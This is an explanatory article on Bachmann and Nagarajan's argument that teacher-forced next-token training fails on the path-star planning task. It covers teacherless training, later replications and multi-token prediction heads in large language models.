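# Gregor Bachmann's case for teacherless and multi-token training

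## The failure that the proposal is meant to fix

Language models are usually trained by next-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued that this training can fail completely on tasks that require planning, even when the test problems are the same kind as the training problems. They also reported that predicting several future tokens at once can avoid the failure in some settings. The two contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Bachmann was then at ETH Zürich and Nagarajan at Google Research. Slides for a later talk by Nagarajan, *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, list Bachmann at Apple.

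### Training and generation

The paper's argument depends on distinguishing two procedures that are both called "next-token prediction." One is autoregressive generation, in which a trained model produces one token, adds it to the text, and then uses the whole text, including its own output, to produce the next.

During training the model does not read its own output. It receives a problem p together with the correct answer r₁, r₂, …, rₘ, and it has to predict each token of the answer with all the correct earlier tokens in its input. This is teacher-forcing. A model that gets the third token wrong in training still has the correct third token in front of it when it goes on to the fourth. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise a sum of log-probabilities, averaged over the training examples:

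J(θ) = E[ log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(rₘ | p, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁) ]

Here P is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the correct token. A term reaches its maximum of zero when that probability is one.

The best-known criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate during generation. If a model has a 1% chance of error at every token, it has a more than 86% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that it assumes the model predicts the next token well whenever the text so far is correct. Such a model has learned a good plan but carries it out unreliably. A program that checks the model's output and backtracks after mistakes might still get the right answer.

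A common defence of next-token prediction also leaves out training. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any distribution over text. But teacher-forcing may not find the right predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan claim that on some tasks it will not. Where it fails, a checking program cannot help, because the model has no good plan to recover.

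### The path-star task

The argument concerns lookahead tasks, in which a model must work out a later token before it can write an earlier one. The test case is a small puzzle called the path-star task. A path-star graph has a central node with several separate arms running outward. G(d,l) is a graph with d arms, in which each path has l nodes, counting the centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the centre as its starting point, and the end of one arm as its goal. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

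Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms of four nodes each, a G(3,4):

Edges, in one shuffled order: 4-5, 10-6, 8-2, 4-9, 2-7, 1-3, 5-10, 4-8, 9-1
Start: 4
Goal: 7
Answer: 4 8 2 7

The first node of each edge is the one nearer the centre. The node numbers are arbitrary labels that change from one graph to the next.

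Someone who starts at 4 can go to 8, 5 or 9, and the edges around 4 don't show which is right. Going backward from 7 involves no choice, because only one edge leads into 7, from 2; only one leads into 2, from 8; and only one leads into 8, from 4. Reversing that chain gives the answer. The only hard token is therefore the 8 that follows the 4. To write it with confidence, the model must already have traced the path back from 7 or followed every path out of 4 to its end.

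### How teacher-forcing can go wrong

For this example, the training sum has four terms. The opening 4 is easy because the prompt gives it as the start. When the model has to predict 2, teacher-forcing has already put the correct 8 in its input, so the model only needs to find the edge that begins with 8 and copy its other end. It can find 7 the same way once the correct 2 is in its input, and the prompt also gives 7 as the goal, so neither prediction requires planning.

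Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from his coach. They distinguish it from the shortcuts that researchers had already found in language models, which connect features of the problem with the answer and fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The Clever Hans cheat instead uses one part of the answer to get the next. It works on every training graph, so more data of the same kind does not rule it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the model to learn it early in training because the lookup is so simple.

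After that, the model learns nothing more from predicting 2 and 7. If it had had to derive them from the prompt alone, it could have learned to find the node before 7, then repeated that step to reach 8. With the cheat, the only loss term left to improve is the one for the first choice, 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the indecipherable token, because the cheat cannot fit it and the model has to learn it without help from the rest of the path.

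Bachmann argues that the task is hard because the model must find a whole chain of steps at once. Each step might be a rule such as "find the current node in the list and copy the token a certain number of places before it", and only one such rule is correct. A model that gets all but one step right still ends up at an arbitrary node and scores no better than one that gets every step wrong, so training gives it no partial credit to learn from.

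Proposition 3 of the paper states this in general terms. Suppose a task requires l steps in sequence, each with a discrete output, and the learner has at least C candidate procedures for each step. Suppose also a single wrong procedure completely changes the first k tokens of the answer. A learner whose only feedback comes from those k tokens then needs time that grows at least in proportion to C^l. With ten candidates per step, four steps give 10,000 combinations and twenty steps give 10²⁰.

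This is the least secure part of the argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their case as empirical and conceptual and offer no formal proof. The assumptions also fit the path-star task imperfectly, because every backward step in it is the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a learner that tends to reuse one procedure would have only about C possibilities to try. They list other exceptions. A very short path leaves little to search, and earlier training may already have taught the model something like the solution. If the graph is small enough for the training data to cover every ordering of its edges, the model can memorise where the answer sits in each ordering.

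### The experiment

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 examples, with node labels chosen at random from 100 values. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so a failure could not come from unfamiliar sizes. They trained two models from scratch, GPT-Mini, which is a 12-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models), and Mamba, which is a recurrent model. They also tried GPT2-Large, a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text.

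GPT-Mini, GPT2-Large and Mamba all did about as well as a model that picks one of the d arms at random and follows it to the end, which succeeds once in d attempts. On G(2,5), they wrote the correct path 49.8%, 48.9% and 48.5% of the time, respectively. On G(5,5), the figures were 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%. The smallest of these graphs has only eight edges, which allow 40,320 orderings, far fewer than the 200,000 training examples. The models could in principle have memorised the orderings, but they still stayed near chance.

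The results for GPT2-Large, in percent, include a test for the cheat and two controls:

| | G(2,5) | G(2,20) | G(5,5) | G(10,5) | G(20,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (1/d) | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Full path, standard training | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Rest of the arm after a random first step | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Full path, reversed answers | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
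| First choice only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

To detect the cheat, the authors placed a random neighbour of the centre in the answer and let the model continue. In the small example, they would write 4 5 and see whether the model continues with 10 6, although the goal is 7. On every shape except G(20,5), all three models followed the arm they were given between 95.9% and 100% of the time. On G(20,5), all three scored zero. The authors attribute this to difficulty fitting even the training data at that size, though a zero is hard to reconcile with GPT2-Large getting 3.5% of complete paths right.

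A related test shows that this failure happens at the first choice and does not come from errors compounding along the path. When given the correct first choice, GPT-Mini completed the path almost without error, even on paths of 40 nodes.

One control reversed the answers, so the model had to write 7 2 8 4. Each prediction was then a lookup that involved no choice. All three models scored between 96.2% and 100% on every shape except G(20,5), where GPT2-Large scored 99.9% and the other two scored zero. The models could therefore learn the backward steps when the answer came in that order.

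The other control removed the rest of the path and trained GPT2-Large on the first choice alone. Its accuracy stayed at chance, so the first choice is hard by itself. The cheat therefore does its harm by removing supervision that could have made the first choice easier, rather than by steering the model away from a choice that was already easy.

### Later tests of the failure

In 2024, Frydenlund repeated all three experiments with a smaller transformer and two million training graphs for each setting, using paths of five nodes and two to five arms. None of the eleven runs per setting learned the standard task or the first choice alone, but every run learned the reversed version. He also proved that this type of left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in finding it during training. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also describes the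 problem as one of optimisation, not model capacity.

Frydenlund suspected that his models were overfitting to accidental patterns in a finite set of graphs. For a second study, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in total. His models still could not learn the standard task, even with nine nodes. They did learn it when he listed the edges of each arm in order from the centre outward, still mixed in with those of the other arms. A left-to-right model can only pass information forward through the list, so with shuffled edges it needs one rule for edges listed in path order (8-2 before 2-7) and another for edges listed in reverse (10-6 before 5-10). Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the way the puzzle presents the graph. Frydenlund considers it an open question why the first choice is so hard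 to learn on its own.

More data and a different training signal can overcome the failure. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), Trainin, Abend and colleagues trained left-to-right models to predict the edge list as well as the answer, using up to 50 million examples. These models learned the task, although the number of examples they needed rose rapidly with the size of the graph. Their accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. Trainin and colleagues link the first jump to single-edge lookups and the second to the harder first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan's account predicts this order, but here the models eventually got past the plateau. The original result is best read as showing a severe inefficiency under one common training set-up, not as proof that next-token models can never learn the task. The inefficiency recurs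 in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), where next-token models again levelled off at about 20% on G(5,5).

### Scope of the claim

Many people have given the puzzle to a chatbot and seen it find the path. In an *FAQ* that he wrote without Bachmann, Nagarajan replies that this does not bear on the result, which is about what a model can learn from demonstrations with a given training objective. If developers collect many worked examples of a skill that current models lack and train a model on them by next-token prediction, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that the model will always acquire the skill. Nagarajan grants that reinforcement learning, or letting the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, could solve the puzzle, but in the experiment the model had to begin with the answer.

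It is uncertain how far the failure extends beyond the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest story-writing as a parallel, since an author may need to choose a backstory before writing the conflict it later explains. A model trained on finished novels can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page, so it may never learn to plan them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has the problem at all. Frydenlund doubts that the failure extends much beyond tasks where the model must rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

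Nagarajan's *FAQ* narrows the claim further. The striking form of the failure requires arms that do not branch, so that each revealed node determines the next one, but language does branch. It also requires all the paths to have the same length. He expects that a model trained on graphs of varying complexity would solve the task, with the easier graphs serving as a curriculum for the harder ones.

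## Teacherless training and what it achieved

If the Clever Hans cheat depends on the correct tokens in the model's input, removing those tokens should prevent it. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with teacherless training, in which the model must predict the whole answer from the prompt alone. Models learned the path-star task almost perfectly in five of the 18 combinations of model and graph, and failed completely in the other 13.

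### The objective

Teacherless training keeps the prompts and targets of ordinary training and changes only the answer tokens in the input. A dummy token, written here as •, replaces each one. The sum to maximise becomes

J(θ) = E[ log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, •) + … + log P(rₘ | p, •, …, •) ]

The last term contains m − 1 dummy tokens. They carry no information about the path and only mark how far along the answer the model is. For the small G(3,4) graph, where the start is 4, the goal is 7 and the answer is 4 8 2 7, the two kinds of training compare as follows:

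| Token to predict | Answer tokens in the input, teacher-forcing | Answer tokens in the input, teacherless |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none |
| 8 | 4 | • |
| 2 | 4 8 | • • |
| 7 | 4 8 2 | • • • |

With the 8 missing from its input, the teacherless model cannot use the cheat to predict the 2 and has to work it out from the edge list and the goal. It can still copy the 4 and the 7 from the prompt.

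During generation, the model reads the same dummy tokens instead of its own output, so it can produce the whole answer in a single pass. Frydenlund points out that this makes it a kind of non-autoregressive model, which treats the answer tokens as independent given the prompt. In ordinary writing, a model that picks each word separately may mix two good sentences into a bad one. This problem does not arise in the path-star task because there is only one correct answer.

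### Origin in faster generation

The dummy tokens come from research on making text generation faster. A large model normally loads all its parameters from memory for each token it writes, which takes longer than the calculation itself. In *PaSS*, Monea, Joulin and Grave (2023) added a few "look-ahead" tokens to the end of the text, so that one pass through the model produces the next token and a draft of several more. A second pass checks the draft and rejects tokens by a rule that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. Monea and colleagues kept the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fixed and trained only the new tokens' embeddings (their numerical representations), and generation became up to 30% faster.

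Bachmann and Nagarajan credit the method to them but use it for another purpose. They train the model itself on the dummy tokens, hoping it will learn something it does not learn from teacher-forcing. They take its predictions as the final answer, with no second pass to check them.

### Results on the path-star task

The models and the training data were the same as in the standard experiment. These are the percentages of test graphs for which each model wrote the full path correctly after teacherless training:

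| Graph | Chance (1/d) | GPT-Mini | GPT2-Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(2,5) | 50 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| G(2,10) | 50 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| G(2,20) | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| G(5,5) | 20 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| G(10,5) | 10 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| G(20,5) | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT2-Large succeeded on four of the six shapes, GPT-Mini only on the smallest, and Mamba on none. GPT2-Large is larger than the other two and was the only one already trained on ordinary text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and earlier training.

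Teacherless models that fail have zero accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because they cannot use the cheat to follow a random arm to its end. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that in most cases the models could not fit even the training data.

An independent test in *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gave similar results. A GPT2-style transformer trained in the same teacherless way solved G(2,5) but not G(5,5) or G(2,20), which matches GPT-Mini's results more closely than GPT2-Large's. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Hu and colleagues generated fresh graphs for every batch, which makes the task easier than training on a fixed set of 200,000. The failures on larger graphs therefore do not come only from a shortage of examples.

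Training settings may account for some of them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* used ten times Bachmann and Nagarajan's weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) in its experiments on the fixed set, and this raised the success rates of methods that predict several steps ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained a GPT-Mini-style model on three-digit addition, where carrying makes the leading digits of the sum depend on the later ones. Teacherless training needed fewer iterations than the standard format but slightly more than training on reversed answers.

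### How the successful models learn the path

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a teacherless model learns the backward solution on its own. In the small example, it would first learn to find the 2, one step back from the goal, and then repeat the step to find the 8.

Their evidence is GPT2-Large's accuracy on individual tokens while it trained on G(5,5). Accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal and last on the node next to the centre, as the explanation predicts. However, this evidence covers only one model on one graph shape and does not show what the model was computing internally.

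A model that learns this way has to do a lot of computation before it chooses an arm. It cannot output the 2 and read it back later, because its output never enters its input. To produce the 8, it must already have found the 2 and stored it in its internal representations. On G(2,10), tracing the path back from the goal to the first choice takes eight steps, and GPT2-Large did this or some equivalent computation for 98.8% of the test graphs.

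Earlier theoretical work had shown that intermediate steps can make a hard task learnable when they come before the answer. Here the useful steps come after the token that depends on them, but some models still benefit from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan say existing theory does not fully explain this.

### Whether teacher-forcing is to blame

Replacing the answer tokens in the input with dummy tokens raised GPT2-Large's accuracy on G(5,5) and G(10,5) from chance to near-perfect. The kinds of graph and the targets stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the revealed tokens caused the failure in that set-up. It does not show whether teacher-forcing would fail in other set-ups, or whether a model can succeed only without it.

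Hu and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the claim that the cheat leaves the model with a hard problem. They prove that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is known to be hard for the gradient-based methods that train neural networks. The proof builds parity problems into path-star graphs, so it is weaker evidence about graphs with random labels.

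Hu and colleagues' own model, the Belief State Transformer, nevertheless solved all three graph shapes with correct answer tokens in its input. It has one encoder for the beginning of a text and another for the end, and it learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Predicting the token before the end trains it to work backward from the goal. When they removed either the backward encoder or the backward prediction, accuracy fell to chance.

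Frydenlund examined the question more systematically in 2024. After reproducing the failure with his small left-to-right transformer, he changed the order of the edges, the position of the question (the start and goal), the architecture and the training samples. He counted a run as successful if the model wrote at least 95% of paths correctly. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, out of 11 in nearly every setting:

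| Model and training | Order of the graph | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, teacher-forced, question last | Arms kept intact | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Left-to-right, teacher-forced, question first | Arms kept intact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left-to-right, teacher-forced, question first | Edges shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder, teacher-forced, paired samples | Edges shuffled | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
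| Bidirectional, partly masked answers, paired samples, more layers | Edges shuffled | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Bidirectional, no teacher, paired samples, more layers | Edges shuffled | 100 | 100 | 91 | 64 |

When the arms were kept intact and only their order varied, a teacher-forced model could learn the task every time if the question came before the graph. But this version is much easier. The first node of an arm is always a fixed distance before the last, so the model can find it by counting back from the goal without following any edges. When Frydenlund shuffled the edges individually, putting the question first made no difference.

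Hardly any graphs appeared in the training data with more than one goal. Frydenlund thought this encouraged overfitting, so he added a second copy of each graph with a different goal ("paired samples" in the table). He used ordinary teacher-forcing to train an encoder-decoder model, which reads the graph in both directions but writes the answer from left to right. With paired samples, this model succeeded in four of 44 runs. With two extra copies per graph instead of one, it succeeded in five of 11 runs on graphs with three arms, but never on graphs with four or five. The left-to-right model still never succeeded on shuffled edges.

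These few runs succeeded even though the cheat was available throughout, so the cheat makes the task harder to learn but not impossible. Since most runs failed, the successes do not show that teacher-forcing is harmless.

The best results came from bidirectional models, in which every position can use information from every other, including the empty positions where the answer will go. One of them was trained without a teacher and did nearly as well as the partly masked version, which had some of the correct answer tokens in its input during training. Removing the teacher was not enough by itself, though. The bidirectional models also had the paired samples and more layers, and without these the partly masked version succeeded in only 36% of runs with two arms and none with more. Frydenlund could not fully explain why bidirectional models did so much better than encoder-decoder models, which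 also read the graph in both directions.

### Learning the task with a teacher

In his 2025 study, Frydenlund returned to left-to-right models and asked whether they could learn the task from shuffled edges with teacher-forcing still in place. He used small eight-layer transformers, put the question before the graph and ran each setting five times. The graphs had two to five arms and paths of five to 15 nodes, with larger ones tried only while the smaller ones were still being solved. In this setting, the standard task remained unlearnable, but several modest changes to the training made it learnable on small graphs:

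- He hid some of the correct answer tokens in the input, or replaced them with random nodes.
- He trained the model to rank the remaining nodes of the path at every step, with nearer ones above more distant ones and all of them above nodes from other arms. This is a multi-token objective and so departs from pure next-token prediction.
- He let the question name any node on the correct arm as the goal, then tested the model with the usual goal at the end.
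- He mixed paths of different lengths.
- He trained the model on graphs whose arms branched, so that a revealed node did not always determine the next one, and tested it on ordinary path-star graphs.

Frydenlund's explanation is that each change gives the model smaller versions of the problem to learn from. In the small example, if the question names 8 as the goal, the model only has to copy the first choice from the prompt. A goal of 2 requires one backward step, and a goal of 7 requires two. A model can learn these in turn, even though it can still use the cheat to predict the rest of the path. Frydenlund concludes that preventing the cheat is unnecessary as long as training includes some of these intermediate problems. In the standard task, surplus information in the input hides these problems, an effect he calls supervision adulteration.

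The same reasoning explains why teacherless training sometimes works. To predict the 2 with every earlier answer token hidden, the model must take the first of the two backward steps needed for the 8. This is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, in which the model learns from the later tokens how to find the first choice. Frydenlund mainly disagrees with their wider conclusion. He argues that the path-star result gives little reason to doubt next-token prediction as a way of teaching planning, because small changes to the task remove the failure.

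He also questions whether planning is the difficulty. In one experiment, the model had to begin by listing each arm's first and last nodes as a pair, which requires following every arm but not choosing among them. The models learned to identify and sort the nodes but usually could not pair them correctly, and only four of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be following a chain of edges internally. The first choice still requires this computation, so the finding changes the description of the failure more than its practical effect.

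The changes are also fragile. Hu and colleagues had found that naming an intermediate node as the goal did not help. When Frydenlund repeated his version with a fixed dataset, 100 possible labels and the question after the graph, as in the original experiment, only three of 20 runs succeeded. None of his methods scaled well to more arms or longer paths. His results, like Trainin and colleagues' later experiments with far more data, refute the idea that left-to-right models cannot learn the task with a teacher, but his methods do not teach it reliably.

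### Limits of the proposal and other remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan call their evidence for teacherless training preliminary and present the method as a possible inspiration for alternatives to next-token prediction. They see chain-of-thought supervision, where the training examples include the intermediate steps before the answer, as a more immediate remedy. Reversing the path provides those steps in the path-star task. They are less sure what the equivalent would be for a task such as writing a story, where nobody has recorded how the writer arrived at the plot.

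They are also cautious about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. A model that cannot plan may almost never produce a good plan to reward. On the path-star task, a guess is right once in d attempts, so rewards would be frequent. But a reward for choosing the right arm gives the model no more information than the correct first node would, and GPT2-Large learned nothing when trained on that node alone. Reinforcement learning would probably also have to encourage the model to write out intermediate steps.

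Nagarajan asks in his *FAQ* whether a better objective during initial training would save data and computation even where reinforcement learning or chain-of-thought works. He also doubts that these methods suit every skill, because rewards may be very sparse in creative work and some tasks may not break down into steps a model can write out.

Nagarajan expected mixed path lengths to help, as they did in Frydenlund's experiments, because a model needs some stepwise supervision to learn a task with many steps. He thinks the path-star task matters because it shows that the training data may already contain this supervision and the training method may waste it. The waste could matter even when a model eventually learns the skill. The standard model learned three-digit addition, for example, but took longer than the teacherless one. Nagarajan adds that the question extends beyond language, because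 developers also use next-token prediction to model proteins.

Frydenlund also holds that the original answers contain enough supervision if the training does not obscure it. Some of his remedies require the developer to understand the task's structure well enough to supply branching graphs, shorter paths or intermediate goals. Hiding input tokens and predicting several future tokens require less of this knowledge, so they are easier to try on ordinary text.

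## Multi-token prediction with extra output heads

The multi-token objective in wide use today is multi-token prediction (MTP). The model has several output heads, and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta introduced its current form in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), which appeared at the same conference as Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper. MTP solves some path-star graphs on which next-token prediction fails, but not others. Developers of large models use it mainly to generate text faster.

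### The method

Gloeckle and colleagues divide the model into a shared trunk, which contains most of the layers, and n heads. Each head is one further transformer layer, and all the heads share a final output layer that turns their results into probabilities. After the trunk has read the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the one after it, and so on. Training minimises the loss

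Lₙ = − Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

With n = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. For a fair comparison, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for every head they added, so the parameter count stayed the same.

After training, the developer can discard the extra heads and generate text with the first head alone, as in any autoregressive model. The extra heads then affect the output only through what the trunk learned from them. Alternatively, the developer can keep them to draft several tokens for the first head to check, much as the look-ahead tokens of Monea and colleagues do.

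### MTP on the small graph

On the small G(3,4) graph, where the answer is 4 8 2 7, a model with three heads has these targets:

| Answer tokens in the input | First head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | 7 | – |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | – | – |

The first column of targets is the same as in ordinary teacher-forcing. The input contains the correct 8 when the first head predicts the 2, so that head can still use the Clever Hans cheat, which isn't available in teacherless training.

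Multi-token training differs from ordinary training in the row where the model has read only the 4. The third head can copy the 7 from the prompt, but the second head must predict the 2 without the 8, as a teacherless model would, so it has to take the first backward step from the goal. The first head can then use whatever the shared trunk learns from this.

The extra heads can use their own cheat farther along the path. Once the 8 is in the input, the second head can just follow the edges 8-2 and 2-7, because the arms do not branch. Only predictions made at the centre or earlier require the model to work out which arm is correct.

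The number of heads should therefore matter. In a path of l nodes, the node just before the goal is l − 2 places after the centre, so a model needs at least l − 2 heads for one of them to predict it from the centre. That prediction takes a single backward step from the goal. Two heads are enough in the small graph, but G(2,20) would need 18. With only four heads on G(2,20), the easiest prediction from the centre would be the fifth node, which is 15 backward steps from the goal.

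### The explanation from Meta

The link between the two papers is slight. Gloeckle and colleagues cite Bachmann and Nagarajan once in their main text, for the point that some tokens matter more than others in producing useful text. Their main experiments do not include the path-star task. In a section they label as speculation, they suggest that MTP helps by reducing the mismatch between teacher-forcing and autoregressive generation.

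One of their two arguments for this concerns choice points, which are tokens that are hard to predict and that determine what follows. The tokens that depend on a choice point are also hard to predict from any position before it. The head that predicts k tokens ahead has k loss terms that use a position before the choice point to predict either the choice itself or a token after it. With n heads, the choice therefore affects 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 terms, while an inconsequential token counts only n times, once for each head. With four heads, the weights are 10 and 4.

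The other argument uses information theory. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known, and I(X;Y) is the information that the two tokens share. Then

H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The first line corresponds to next-token prediction and the second to MTP with two heads. Gloeckle and colleagues set aside H(Y|X) because it appears again when the model predicts from the next position. The remaining terms differ only in that the shared information counts twice in the second line, so MTP training puts more emphasis on aspects of the next token that matter for what comes later.

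Neither argument fully explains how MTP could solve the path-star task. Extra weight on the first choice would not be enough, since that choice is hard to learn even by itself. The extra heads have a more relevant benefit: they require the model to find intermediate nodes that the cheat would otherwise supply.

### Results in 2024

The strongest results were in programming. Gloeckle and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter MTP model solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The smallest of the six model sizes they tried, 300 million parameters, did worse with MTP than without it.

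More heads did not always help. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code, four heads gave the best results on both MBPP and HumanEval. The share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt was 30.0% with one head, 33.8% with four and 30.7% with eight. The advantage shrank with longer training. After a trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, four heads still beat one on MBPP, by 43.1% to 40.7%, but their first-attempt scores on HumanEval were level.

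The results on ordinary language were mixed. On six standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, a model with two heads matched the next-token model, and one with four did slightly worse. Both MTP models wrote better summaries than the next-token model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-head model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion, and the four-head model did worse throughout.

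Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, later trained 7-billion-parameter models on general web text. The MTP model with four heads scored below next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks. After further training on code, the MTP model was slightly ahead on MBPP and slightly behind on HumanEval, so the programming advantage was much less clear than in the original study.

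The gain in speed was more consistent. When Gloeckle and colleagues used the extra heads of a four-head model to draft tokens, generation became 3.0 times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on text.

### Use in large models

By October 2026, MTP was common in large models. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 among those trained with it. He says MTP can improve performance but is mainly used to speed up generation.

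NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) claims both benefits for a model with 120 billion parameters. It says MTP consistently improved validation loss and benchmark accuracy, but its section on MTP gives figures only for speed. When the model drafted seven tokens at a time, it advanced by an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1.

Other reports also treat MTP as a way to save time. *AngelSpec* (2026) describes Hy3, a model trained with a single MTP layer. During generation, Hy3 can apply this layer repeatedly to draft several tokens, but the layer then takes its own predictions as input, which it never did in training. *AngelSpec* retrains the layer on its own predictions to correct this. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) measured a system that drafted two tokens at a time. It advanced by a median of 2.37 to 2.60 tokens per check, depending on workload,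 but the speedup was smaller because drafting and checking also take time.

Many of these models use a different design from Meta's. In the version introduced with DeepSeek-V3, the prediction modules run in sequence, and each later module also receives the correct tokens up to the one it has to predict. In the small graph, the second module would receive the correct 8 before predicting the 2, so it could use the cheat instead of learning to look ahead. This design therefore lacks the feature of Meta's that most resembles teacherless training.

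MTP may also interfere with next-token prediction. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and his co-authors trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. MTP made generation 1.38 to 1.75 times as fast, but it made next-token predictions slightly worse and left average accuracy on multiple-choice tests almost unchanged, at 58.7% compared with 58.8% without it.

Teoh later proposed a cause. Let p be an extra head's probabilities for a token, q the model's own next-token probabilities for the same token once it has read everything before it, and x the correct token. The error that drives training can be split in two:

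p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part trains the extra head to match the model's own later prediction, which makes its drafts acceptable. The second part is mostly noise, and Teoh finds that it disrupts both kinds of prediction, more so in larger models. When he removed the second part from the training of the trunk and the extra heads, next-token prediction, drafting speed and benchmark accuracy all improved in models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

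### Tests on the path-star task

Zuhri and colleagues tested both designs on path-star graphs. They trained small eight-layer transformers on 300,000 graphs of each shape, with node labels drawn from 30 values. The table shows the percentage of correct paths:

| Training | G(3,3) | G(3,5) | G(5,3) | G(5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Meta's MTP, two heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
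| Meta's MTP, four heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek's MTP, two heads | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek's MTP, four heads | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token-order prediction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results for G(3,5) fit the argument about reach. From the centre of a five-node path, the second of Meta's heads predicts a node two backward steps from the goal, and the third predicts a node one step from it. Meta's design solved the task with four heads but only partly with two. DeepSeek's design stayed at chance, as one would expect if its later modules could use the cheat.

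Reach does not fully explain these results. On G(5,3), two heads reach the goal from the centre, yet Meta's design needed four. The extra heads also added parameters, which may have helped. DeepSeek's design solved both of the graph shapes that have three-node paths, so its modules can help with a single backward step even though they receive the correct tokens. On G(5,5), no form of MTP did better than choosing an arm at random. The two scores of 0.1% are far below chance, which suggests that those models had not learned to follow an arm.

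Token-order prediction, Zuhri and colleagues' own method, was the one that solved all four shapes. It adds one output layer, which ranks tokens by how soon they will next appear. After the 4 in the small graph, the correct ranking is 8, then 2, then 7. The ranking can cover the whole path without a separate head for each distance, and Zuhri and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn than predicting the exact token at each distance. Frydenlund's ranking objective, which also made small path-star graphs learnable, uses a similar idea.

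*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* gave MTP enough heads to reach the goal from the centre. With as many graphs and labels as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, MTP still failed to solve all three shapes tested, G(2,10), G(5,5) and G(7,7). The paper's method came close to 100% on each. It trains a small extra network to predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the correct next token. Since that network receives the correct token, the result is further evidence that a model can learn the task without having the answer hidden from it.

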